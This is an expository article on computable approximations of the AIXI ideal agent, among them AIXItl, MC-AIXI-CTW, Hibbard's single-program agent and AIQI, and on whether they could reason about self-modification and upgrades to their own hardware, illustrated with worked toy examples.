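# Bounded approximations of ideal Bayesian agents and their reasoning about self-modification

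## The ideal agent and the question about its approximations

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of predicting data from an unknown source with the standard theory of making a series of decisions under uncertainty. AIXI starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because the calculation never finishes. Researchers use it as a standard of comparison and write approximate agents, which are programs with finite resources that imitate AIXI or a similar ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) puts this kind of ideal at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, beyond systems that outperform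 large organisations of people.

Unlike the ideal agent, an approximate agent runs on hardware that its actions can change. It might buy memory, rewrite its own planning routine, or do something that makes it lose half its processors. The problem is whether it can predict how such a change would affect it.

The question came up in 2024, in an online exchange about how AIXI would treat damage to its own machinery. A commenter argued that if an approximate agent's model of the world includes a rough model of itself, it should have little trouble with actions that reduce its computing capacity. The commenter thought large upgrades would be harder. The agent might find some rough trend, but it could not say how much better things would go if it made itself ten times smarter and the new version then did the same, and so on N times. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo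 whose variant of AIXI was under discussion, granted that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases. He called it an open question whether his variant could pursue extra computing resources.

How bounded approximations of an ideal Bayesian agent would reason about self-modification still seems to be an open question. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, speak well of reflective AIXI, a version that can consider possible worlds containing agents like itself. They add that it is unclear how this version would treat recursive self-improvement, because it still has unlimited computation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, was more confident, judging that a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain would probably improve itself, since that helps to increase reward. But AIXI proper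 has no faster or larger version of itself to become. The question applies only to machines that fall short of the ideal, so the ideal has to be described first.

### How AIXI learns and chooses

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent emits an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps a history to the next action, and an environment maps a history and the latest action to the next percept (or to a probability for each possible percept). The agent and the environment each compute on a private tape that the other cannot read, so the agent's own thinking is not part of the world it acts on.

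The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. This is difficult because the agent doesn't know the environment. If it did, it could find the best way to behave by trying every possibility, given enough time, because finitely many actions, percepts and cycles allow only finitely many ways to behave.

A Bayesian agent handles that ignorance with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it regards as possible. Before any evidence arrives, each environment in the class has a weight, its prior probability. As percepts come in, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the weights add up to one. The outcome is the posterior. For environment $i$ with prior weight $w_i$, actions $a_{1:t}$ and percepts $e_{1:t}$,

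$$w_i(\text{history}) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

where $\nu_i(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $i$ produces those percepts when the agent takes those actions.

AIXI differs from other Bayesian agents in its choice of class and prior. The class holds every computable environment (strictly, every lower semicomputable one, a term explained later). The prior, which Solomonoff devised for prediction, gives an environment with a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. This is the probability that fair coin tosses would spell out the program, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter traces these two choices to Epicurus, who taught that one should discard no hypothesis that fits the facts, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

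He then writes the whole agent in a single line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight to each complete run of percepts:

$$W(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The sum runs over all programs $q$ that print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when $U$ feeds them the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so the sum excludes any program that gets a past percept wrong, which is the only way the agent learns.

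The second step picks the action:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\,\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\,\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\,\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\,W(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The large bracket is the reward still to come in one imagined future, and multiplying it by $W$ weights that future by its plausibility.

The operations on the left do the planning, and they alternate because actions and percepts do. A sum over $e_k$ averages over what the environment might return, which the agent does not control. A max over the next action assumes that the agent will choose as well as it can, given what it has just seen. A true average would require dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the past, but that total is the same whatever the agent does next, so leaving it out changes no decision.

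A toy case shows the machinery at work. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, no observations, a reward of 0 or 1, and a lifetime of four cycles. Suppose also that only two programs are in the running:

- Program A, 10 bits long, pays 1 for left and 0 for right, always.
- Program B, 12 bits long, does the same for two cycles and then switches, paying 1 for right and 0 for left.

The weights $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$ are in a ratio of four to one, so they normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. In the first two cycles both programs predict a reward of 1 for going left, so the agent goes left, receives 1 each time, and learns nothing about which program is true. In cycle 3 their predictions differ. Either action will reveal the true program, so the agent will receive 1 in the last cycle regardless. The expected total reward over the two remaining cycles is $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$ for going left now and $0.2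 + 1 = 1.2$ for going right. The agent goes left and receives 0. This rules out program A, which predicted 1, so the agent goes right in cycle 4.

The percepts can rule out a program completely only because the programs are deterministic. AIXI needs no new principle to handle noise because, as Hutter points out, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. If each environment flips its reward one time in ten and the prior weights stay the same, program A gives the percepts 1, 1, 0 the probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$, and program B gives them $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives A a posterior probability of 4/13 and B a posterior probability of 9/13.

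| After cycle | Action | Reward | A / B without noise | A / B with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 1 | left | 1 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.31 / 0.69 |

The noisy agent also goes right in cycle 4, where it expects a reward of 0.65 for going right and 0.35 for going left, but it has not ruled anything out.

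Two features of the toy example carry over to AIXI. First, program lengths depend on the choice of $U$. On a machine where B was the shorter program by two bits, the agent would have gone right in cycle 3. Hutter's definition allows any reasonable universal machine, so "AIXI" names a family of agents that may start with different leanings. Second, the agent needs an enormous amount of computation. Even with two actions and two percepts, a lifetime of twenty cycles has about 1.1 trillion possible histories. For each one, AIXI must add up the weights of infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything. The planning is finite, but no amount of hardware can finish the sum over programs.

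### What a computer can get close to

"Uncomputable" covers several conditions, some of which still allow approximation. Wyeth and Hutter give the standard definition of the mildest one. A function $f$ is lower semicomputable if there is a computable function $\phi(x,k)$ that never decreases as $k$ grows and approaches $f(x)$ from below in the limit.

The weight that Solomonoff's prior gives to a string of data can be approximated by running every program for longer and longer, and adding $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to a total for each program $q$ that prints the string. The total can only go up, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. If a 5-bit program is still running, it might yet add 1/32, or it might never stop. The same difficulty explains why the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one, since some programs stop producing output partway through. Such a defective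 probability distribution is called a semimeasure, and Wyeth and Hutter use it to allow for the interaction ending early.

Limit-computability is a weaker condition. A program may change its answer in either direction, but only finitely many times, and it gives no signal when its answer is final. For example, whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable. A second program can output "no", run the given program, and change its output to "yes" if the given program halts. The output changes at most once and ends up correct, but someone who still sees "no" after a year cannot know whether it is final.

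A posterior probability is a ratio, so when the estimates of its numerator and denominator are both increasing, the ratio can rise or fall. A machine that computes for longer and longer before acting may therefore prefer left, then right, then left again. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that it is not, but that a version that accepts falling short of the best expected reward by a small margin $\varepsilon$ is limit-computable.

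Even that version gives an actual machine only an endless series of provisional answers. A robot has limited time to act, so an approximate agent uses whatever answer it has when time runs out. The quality of that answer depends on the agent's capacity, meaning the time it has for each decision, its memory, and the size of its hypothesis class. A self-modification is an action that changes the agent's own program, memory or hardware, and a self-upgrade is a self-modification that raises capacity. The agent that exists after a self-modification is the successor, even if it runs on the same machine under the same name.

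In the noisy version of the toy case, one extra bit of capacity can change what an approximate agent does. Suppose one agent can consider programs of up to 11 bits and another can consider programs of up to 12. The small agent has only program A, so after the rewards 1, 1, 0 it attributes the 0 to noise and goes left again, while the large agent goes right.

Suppose each agent considers becoming the other. The large agent can remove B from its list, recalculate, and see that its reduced successor would go left. By the large agent's own beliefs, going left would earn 0.35 in the next cycle instead of the 0.65 it could have had, so the downgrade would lose about 0.31. The small agent cannot make the corresponding calculation, because program B is not among its hypotheses. This is about the simplest form of the asymmetry the commenter had in mind. It is also a favorable case, because the reduction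 only shortens a list, while the damage from a falling anvil would be less orderly.

### Three different things to know about a successor

"Reasoning about an upgrade" can mean at least three things, and the argument about gains and losses depends on which one is meant.

One is predicting the successor's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, from a given history. The large agent did this for the small one.

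Another is predicting its performance, or how much reward it will collect. Someone who knows the actions and has beliefs about the environment can work this out, as the large agent did, but past results can also support an estimate. Suppose the small agent has records of fifty earlier games in which 12-bit agents mostly earned more than 11-bit agents. It then has some reason to expect a gain from upgrading, even if it has no idea which button its successor will press. The commenter's challenge, about an agent that makes itself ten times smarter and then does so again, is also about how much better the outcomes would be, rather than about any particular choice.

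That makes the claim harder to defend than it looks, since performance is often predictable where behaviour is not. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws, fitted curves relating computing power to the performance of AI models, have predicted improvement very well over a limited range. They also cite cases where simple scaling laws broke down, and they warn that margins of error widen fast under exponential growth. A trend might hold for one tenfold step, but assuming it holds for N in a row is much riskier, and the commenter's doubt about that assumption looks reasonable.

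The agent still needs reasons to trust that its successor will use its capacity for what the present agent is trying to achieve, including in situations that neither has met. A good record is not enough, because the 12-bit agents might have been maximising something that merely correlated with reward in those fifty games. Reading the code may give better evidence. If the small agent can check that the upgrade only changes the number 11 to 12, it knows that its successor will weigh hypotheses by the same rule and pursue the same reward. It can know this without predicting any of the successor's actions, but it still does not know how large the gain will be, or whether there will be one. For example, if program A is the true environment and the 0 in cycle 3 was noise, the larger agent's next move is a mistake that the smaller agent would have avoided.

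Knowing the successor's actions might even make trust harder. If the small agent learns that its successor will go right in cycle 4, the upgrade will seem harmful, because the small agent believes only in program A and so expects a reward of 0.1 for going right and 0.9 for going left. If B is the true environment, that judgement is wrong, but the agent would need program B to find out.

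## How computable versions depart from the ideal

No machine can implement AIXI's full hypothesis class, exact posterior weights and exhaustive planning, so a program that imitates AIXI has to cut something, and what it cuts affects what it could infer about a larger version of itself. The 11-bit and 12-bit agents in the toy example differed only in their hypothesis class, but most published designs cut more than that.

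AIXI's theory counts cycles of interaction but not computing time. Hutter illustrates the gap with RSA, a cipher that anyone can break by factoring a very large number into its two primes. AIXI has almost nothing to learn here, because a short program can find the factors and decode the message. The problem is therefore easy by AIXI's standard, but a real machine would take far too long to run that program.

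### AIXItl

An obvious way to make AIXI computable is to consider only environments whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and respond within $t$ steps, leaving the rest of AIXI unchanged. With $|A|$ actions, $|E|$ percepts and a planning horizon of $h$ cycles, Hutter estimates that one decision takes about $(|A|\,|E|)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$ steps. He doesn't think this approach achieves much. In chess, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as any brute-force search with a time limit of $t$, but brute-force players with a reasonable time limit are very poor.

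Hutter's own time-bounded agent, AIXItl, searches over policies instead. Each program it considers is a complete agent, so a chess program that uses shortcuts is as eligible as one that searches blindly. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the programs and takes the action output by the most promising one.

The hard part is telling which program is most promising. The right measure would be the expected reward from following program $p$ from now on, under AIXI's own mixture of all environments. Call this $V_k^p$ for cycle $k$. It is uncomputable, so Hutter makes each program output a number $w_k^p$ along with its action, as a claim about its future reward. A program could win every time by claiming a million, so AIXItl admits only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their value:

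$$w_k^p \le V_k^p \quad \text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history}$$

The whole procedure then goes as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof, in some fixed formal logic, that a particular program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Throw away any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most $t$ steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a claim of zero and an arbitrary action.
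4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, pass the new percept to all the programs, and go back to step 3.

A program can prove a lower bound on the best achievable value, even though that value is uncomputable. The value is lower semicomputable, so a program can add up contributions to it for a fixed time, stop, and output the total so far, which never exceeds the true value. Hutter points out that, given enough time, programs of this kind have provable lower bounds as close as one likes to the best achievable value.

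Hutter's theorem shows that, in every history, AIXItl's highest claim is at least as high as the claim of any program within the bounds $l$ and $t$ whose proof fits into $l_P$ bits. The theorem does not directly compare rewards. A program might play very well without having a short proof of how well it plays, in which case the theorem does not show that AIXItl has any advantage over it. Hutter suspects that good decisions usually come with some sort of justification, but he concedes that it might not translate into a provable number. He also notes that a program may have to take over halfway through another program's plan.

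The cost per decision is of order $2^l \cdot t$. If each program gets one millisecond, this comes to:

| Length limit $l$ | Programs to run (at most, roughly) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. The setup takes even more computation, because checking the proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and $l_P$ will normally be much larger than $l$, since a proof about a program has to describe the program. With $l_P = 200$, a machine running $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $2 \times 10^{39}$ years before its first action.

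The formula also shows that a hardware upgrade would raise the limit on program length only slightly. Doubling the machine's speed allows one more bit, and a tenfold increase allows a little over three. Those three bits make a difference only if a much better program lies just past the old limit.

AIXItl could not be on its own list of candidate programs, either. Its source code is short enough to qualify, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the bounds $l$ and $t$. But it needs about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, and each program on the list is allowed only $t$.

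### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a smaller hypothesis class and less planning than AIXI but keeps Bayes' rule. It is now mostly of historical interest, though people still use it as a baseline.

The agent's hypotheses are context trees. The agent writes its history as a string of bits, and a context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, looking further back in some situations than in others. Context tree weighting (CTW) averages the predictions of all trees up to some maximum depth. There are far too many trees to evaluate one by one, so the algorithm computes the average recursively. Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the time for each update grows only in proportion to the maximum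 depth.

The group's shorter paper, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), describes AIXI's generality as something an approximation can largely preserve. That is a fair description of the design, which assumes nothing about any particular task, but it overstates the generality of the hypothesis class. For example, an environment might reward going left for a thousand cycles and going right ever after. A short program can describe this, so AIXI gives it a reasonable prior weight. A tree that looks back 32 bits can't represent the switch, because it doesn't track time and the last 32 bits may look the same just before and just after the switch. Its averages will drift towards the new pattern once the rewards change, but it cannot predict the change beforehand.

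For planning, the agent replaces the full calculation with Monte Carlo tree search. It plays out imagined futures one at a time, using its model to generate the percepts, and records how well each action turns out on average. It also updates its beliefs within each imagined future, so it can account for the value of actions that would teach it something. This takes far less computation than the full calculation. One of the test tasks is a 4×4 grid with four possible moves and a planning horizon of 12. Even with only two possible percepts per step, there are $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, possible futures. In Kim and Lee's rerun of the task, the agent sampled 40 futures per decision.

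What Veness and colleagues prove concerns the quality of the predictions. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\xi$ the agent's mixture, and $w_\nu$ the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$. Then for any sequence of actions,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e_k} \big(\mu(e_k) - \xi(e_k)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\nu}\Big\{ \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu} + D_n(\mu \,\|\, \nu)\Big\}$$

The left side adds up the squared errors in the agent's probabilities for the next percept over $n$ cycles. $D_n$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions of $\nu$ are from those of the true environment $\mu$ over the same cycles. If $\mu$ is in the class, $D_n$ is zero for that hypothesis, and the agent's total error over infinitely many cycles is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

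Suppose program B is true in the noisy toy game. The 12-bit agent gave B a prior weight of 0.2, so its total error cannot exceed $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The 11-bit agent has only program A. In every cycle after the switch, the bound on its error increases by 1.76 and its actual error increases by 1.28.

Veness and colleagues note a corollary, that if the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model. An agent could therefore find out that its class is too small without knowing what is missing. The 11-bit agent expects left to give a reward nine times in ten, but after the switch it does so only one time in ten. Bayes' rule alone won't reveal the problem, because A is the only program on the list and keeps a posterior probability of 1 whatever happens. The agent would need a separate check on how often its predictions come true. Even then it would learn only that a better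 hypothesis exists, not whether one more bit would be enough to include it.

The theorem covers only prediction, so it doesn't limit how much the agent loses by sampling 40 futures out of billions. The search method that Veness and colleagues generalized produces estimates that converge on the true values given enough time, but a working agent stops searching long before that.

### Hibbard's single most probable program

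Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the idea that a finite universe shouldn't need infinite sets. His hypotheses are programs that always finish, because the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts and functions cannot call themselves. A random number generator supplies the noise. These limits avoid the halting problem and let one calculate how much memory a program needs before running it.

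He then cuts the posterior down to a single program. Given a history $h$, the agent adopts

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

and plans as if this program were the true environment.

Hibbard proves that a computer can find $\lambda(h)$ in finite time. A lookup table that prints the past observations in order always fits the history. If the table is $n$ bits long, it scores $2^{-n}$. Any longer program has a smaller prior weight, so it must score less even if it fits perfectly. Therefore $\lambda(h)$ must be one of the finitely many programs of at most $n$ bits.

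That search is still hopeless in practice, as Hibbard acknowledges. It also gets worse with age, since every extra bit of observation lengthens the table and roughly doubles the number of programs to try. An agent of this kind would need more and more capacity just to go on reasoning in the same way. (His proposal for agents that can't afford the calculation is a self-modeling agent that learns to forecast its own results.)

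Keeping one program makes the agent overconfident. After the rewards 1, 1, 0 in the noisy toy game, a full Bayesian agent expects a reward of 0.65 from going right, while an agent that keeps only B expects 0.9. Both go right, so the mistake doesn't change the action, but it would affect any forecast the agent made of its own future rewards. The agent also has no reason to run an experiment that would tell A from B, because it plans without considering A.

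The most probable program also need not become the true one as evidence builds up. An environment might have an opening phase that it never returns to, and an unlucky run of percepts in that phase can leave a rival program permanently more probable. However, according to Hibbard, the probability of choosing a particular rival goes to zero if some statistic of the history, such as how often a certain pattern occurs, converges to different values under the true program and the rival.

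### AIQI

The agents described so far all reason about what the environment will do. Kim and Lee's AIQI, introduced in February 2026, uses no environment model and does no planning. It builds on Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that learns models of both its own behavior and the world.

AIQI's hypotheses are about the return of an action, which is the sum of rewards over the next $H$ cycles, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per cycle and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds the return down to one of $M$ levels and uses a Bayesian mixture to predict which level each available action will lead to. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks one at random.

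The agent doesn't know the return of its latest action until $H$ cycles have passed. AIQI therefore rotates through $N$ predictors, each handling every $N$th cycle. Because $N$ is at least $H$, the earlier returns each predictor relies on are always complete.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability one, in every environment of the class. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The settings are also demanding. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their conditions require no more than one random action in a thousand, at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 cycles and at least 104 predictors.

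AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that the class must contain the correct predictor of AIQI's own returns. Those returns depend on how AIQI acts, which depends on its predictions, which depend on the class. The known way to meet this requirement is to use a reflective oracle, an idealized device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. Because no computer has such an oracle, this form of AIQI is also an ideal.

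The runnable version, AIQI-CTW, uses context trees. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, a three-card poker game and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI-CTW did better for the same amount of computing time, mainly because it spends no time on planning. To keep the experiment manageable, they had shortened MC-AIXI-CTW's runs and reduced its sampling on the grid, and they say MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing. The result is decent evidence about how the two compare when computing time is limited. However, they also set $N$ equal to $H$, which the theorem does not allow, so the proof doesn't cover the program they ran.

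Learning without a model can lead an agent to avoid the best action, a limitation that bears on self-modification. Kim and Lee describe a game played in short episodes. An agent that plays action 1 at every step gets a reward of 1 at the end. If it starts with action 1 but later plays something else, it gets nothing, and if it starts with any other action, it gets a smaller reward, say 0.2. Suppose the agent learns from records of a player who completes the sequence only one time in ten after starting with action 1. In those records, starting with action 1 earns 0.1 on average, while starting with anything else earns 0.2, so AIQI learns to avoid action 1. An agent with a model of the game could work out from the same records that playing action 1 at every step earns the full reward.

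A successor that inherits its predecessor's records could be in much the same position, because it would judge its options by the results a less capable agent got from them. In Kim and Lee's proof the clumsy player stays in charge forever, but a successor would begin collecting its own records, which should eventually correct the error.

### Converging without knowing how far there is to go

An approximate agent that could measure its distance from the ideal would know how much an upgrade might still gain. This is possible if the agent approximates only the planning. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, show that if the environment is a known, computable probability distribution and the discounting is computable, a computer can find a policy whose value is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best. It can stop looking ahead once the remaining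 rewards are too small to matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it can stop after 29 cycles, because later rewards add at most 0.05.

The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version allowed to fall short of the optimal value by $\varepsilon$ is. One obstacle is that two actions, say left and right, may have exactly the same value. The agent's estimates approach the true values, with left slightly ahead at one moment and right at the next, and no finite amount of computation will establish that the two are equal. A program that has to name the better action might keep changing its answer forever. If a small shortfall is acceptable, either action will do, and the program can settle on one.

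Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not limit-computable covers only Hutter's older definition of expected reward, applied to an endless future, and it holds at least on some universal machines. This definition counts only the futures in which the interaction never stops, and they give an example where this goes wrong. One action gives a reward of 1 and then everything ends, another gives almost no reward and life goes on without further reward, and the agent takes the second. For the recursive definition, which they consider arguably the correct one, their lower bound is too weak to rule out limit-computability. The bounds in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper also leave the question open for an agent with a fixed lifetime, like the one in the toy example. In both of these cases the $\varepsilon$ version is limit-computable.

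A limit-computable answer comes with no bound on its error, and Leike and Hutter's results show that for some universal machines no program could compute one. They build a machine on which AIXI faces choices between two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain search ever succeeds, and otherwise the environment stops. AIXI's values for the two actions always differ by at least 1/8. A computable agent guaranteed to be within 1/9 of the best value would therefore always pick the right action, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. This rules out a computable error bound that shrinks to zero, because an agent with such a bound could keep calculating until it was small enough and then pick the right action every time.

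Solomonoff's beliefs alone are also incomputable, whichever universal machine is used. Suppose a program could compute his predictions to any stated accuracy. Then another program could use it to print, at each step, whichever bit is less likely under those predictions. This second program is computable, so it has some prior weight, say $2^{-20}$, and the probability of its output can never fall below that weight. But each bit it prints at least halves the probability, which is at most $2^{-21}$ after 21 bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

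The agent can partly gauge how far its answer is from the ideal one. The total weight of the programs still running is an upper bound on the weight it has yet to count, though this bound never reaches zero. The agent can also compute for twice as long and check whether its answer changes. An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the approximation is close, but not proof.

An agent with a small model class can learn more about how well it plans given its own beliefs. MC-AIXI-CTW calculates its mixture of context trees exactly, so with enough time it could work out how far its sampled planning falls short of the best play under that mixture. That calculation would not measure how far it falls short of AIXI. Even for AIXItl, Hutter writes only that he expects its behavior to converge on AIXI's "in some sense" as all its bounds grow.

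### When more computing makes a decision worse

Convergence in the limit is compatible with getting worse along the way. Take AIXItl in the last cycle of its life, so that nothing depends on later choices, and suppose that going left has an expected reward of 0.80 and going right 0.60. The agent sees only the claims, which may be lower than these values but never higher. As the time limit $t$ increases, more programs finish and the claims go up:

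| Time limit | Best claim for left | Best claim for right | Choice | Expected reward of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.50 | 0.40 | left | 0.80 |
| medium | 0.50 | 0.55 | right | 0.60 |
| long | 0.75 | 0.58 | left | 0.80 |

The agent has more computing time and better information with the medium limit than with the short one. Every claim is honest, and none has decreased. The agent still makes a worse choice because its knowledge about going right improved before its knowledge about going left.

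Other computable approximations share this problem with AIXItl. Suppose an agent estimates Solomonoff's weights by running programs and counting those that reproduce the past. After a second, a 9-bit program finishes and predicts that choosing left will be rewarded. After an hour, an 8-bit program with twice the weight finishes and predicts that choosing right will be rewarded. After a year, a 7-bit program finishes and predicts left, giving left a total weight of 5/512 against 2/512 for right. If no other program ever finishes, the agent's first prediction was correct, but it switched to the wrong one after an hour and kept it until the end of the year.

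A successor agent with ten times the computing power may do worse than its predecessor in a particular situation, even by the standard of the ideal both approximate. A single decision is therefore a poor test of whether the upgrade was worthwhile.

AIXItl can know in advance that, for the same history, a larger version of itself will never have a lower highest claim, because raising $l$, $t$ or $l_P$ keeps all the old programs and their claims available. In the table, the highest claim rises from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.75. In the last cycle of a lifetime, the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least as high as this claim. The guarantee is weaker in earlier cycles, because a claim describes what would happen if the agent kept using one program, and AIXItl may switch to a different one in the next cycle.

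## How an agent can represent itself

A larger AIXItl's highest claim is never lower than a smaller one's, but this guarantee helps an agent decide whether to upgrade only if the agent connects it with the machine it runs on. AIXI's formula doesn't include that connection. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) adds that the game won't alter the player's brain. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, and that world can change how it thinks.

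### What AIXI's formula leaves out

The separation affects both learning and planning. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and AIXI uses Bayes' rule to update the hypothesis's probability based only on how well it predicts the percepts. No hypothesis assigns a probability to an action, so the agent never treats its own choices as evidence. If a damaged chip makes the agent press the wrong key three times, the agent learns how the world responds to that key, but it learns nothing about the chip from having pressed it.

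AIXI plans by averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions. Its formula uses the best action for every later cycle, whatever has happened to the agent by then, which Wyeth summarizes as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The formula has no term for the chance that the agent will choose differently after being damaged or improved.

The assumption is true for AIXI, because AIXI always finds the best action. An approximate agent that keeps the formula can make serious mistakes. Suppose it has ten cycles left and earns a reward per cycle of 0.5 with half its processors, 0.7 with all of them and 0.8 with twice as many. Perfect play would earn 0.9 per cycle. The agent can sell half its processors for an immediate reward of 0.1, do nothing, or give up 0.1 of reward to double them.

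| Option | Value if all later play is perfect | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell half | 0.1 + 9.0 = 9.1 | 0.1 + 5.0 = 5.1 |
| Do nothing | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Double | −0.1 + 9.0 = 8.9 | −0.1 + 8.0 = 7.9 |

The agent sells, and it ranks the three options in the reverse of the correct order. It overlooks losses and gains equally. The asymmetry the commenter suspected can arise only if the agent has a self-model, meaning beliefs that predict its own actions, computations or performance.

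### Games that an embodied AIXItl loses

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the problem with a game called HeatingUp. As Wyeth describes it, an agent stands in front of a box that allows each visitor one prize. The agent could crack the box open and take all ten prizes, but it would first have to reverse a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Soares argued that AIXI can't account for this danger because it doesn't represent its own computation as happening in hardware.

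A two-player variant quantifies the loss. A robot and its partner get 2 points each if both cooperate. If the robot does the demanding calculation and exploits a cooperative partner, it gets 3 and the partner gets 0. If the partner defects, both get 1. Against a cautious partner that defects whenever the robot heats up, the robot can earn 2 by staying cool and cooperating. AIXItl can't stay cool because it works through the same enormous list of programs in every cycle, so it earns 1.

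Wyeth doesn't think HeatingUp is a good example. If an approximate agent controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn that some of them produce heat, just as it learns anything else. If it doesn't control them, the game is rather unfair, though with some experience the agent could still predict that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on what one counts as part of the agent.

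He suggests a version in which overheating makes the hardware take actions that the agent didn't choose. A simpler case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. (Wyeth's off-policy variant of AIXI, which works out what its past actions really were, is meant for this kind of case.)

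Another game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can read each other's programs. A robot running AIXItl carries cargo worth one dollar, and a trader in the next cell carries cargo worth a hundred. The trader will swap only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory hold a simple program that plainly commits the robot to the trade. A robot running a few hard-coded instructions can win this game, but one running AIXItl never will, however often it plays, because AIXItl writes only to its output register and its own code occupies the program registers.

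This failure depends on how the designer connects AIXItl to its body. If AIXItl's output drives the robot's motors, it can't change its own code. If its output goes to the program registers, every action is a new program for the robot, and AIXItl can make the commitment. But after the first action the robot may no longer be running AIXItl, so theorems about AIXItl don't necessarily apply to what the robot does next. AIXItl also has to choose that first program before it has learned how the registers work. The program will most likely do nothing useful, and AIXItl may not get a second try.

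Restoring AIXItl from a backup avoids some of these problems. AIXItl outputs a program in a language where every program halts, and the robot runs it to the end, then reloads AIXItl from a protected copy. AIXItl can then treat a program as a complicated action. The scheme fails if something damages the copy, or if a stricter trader requires the register holding it to be empty. Even with the backup, AIXItl would not understand that it can die.

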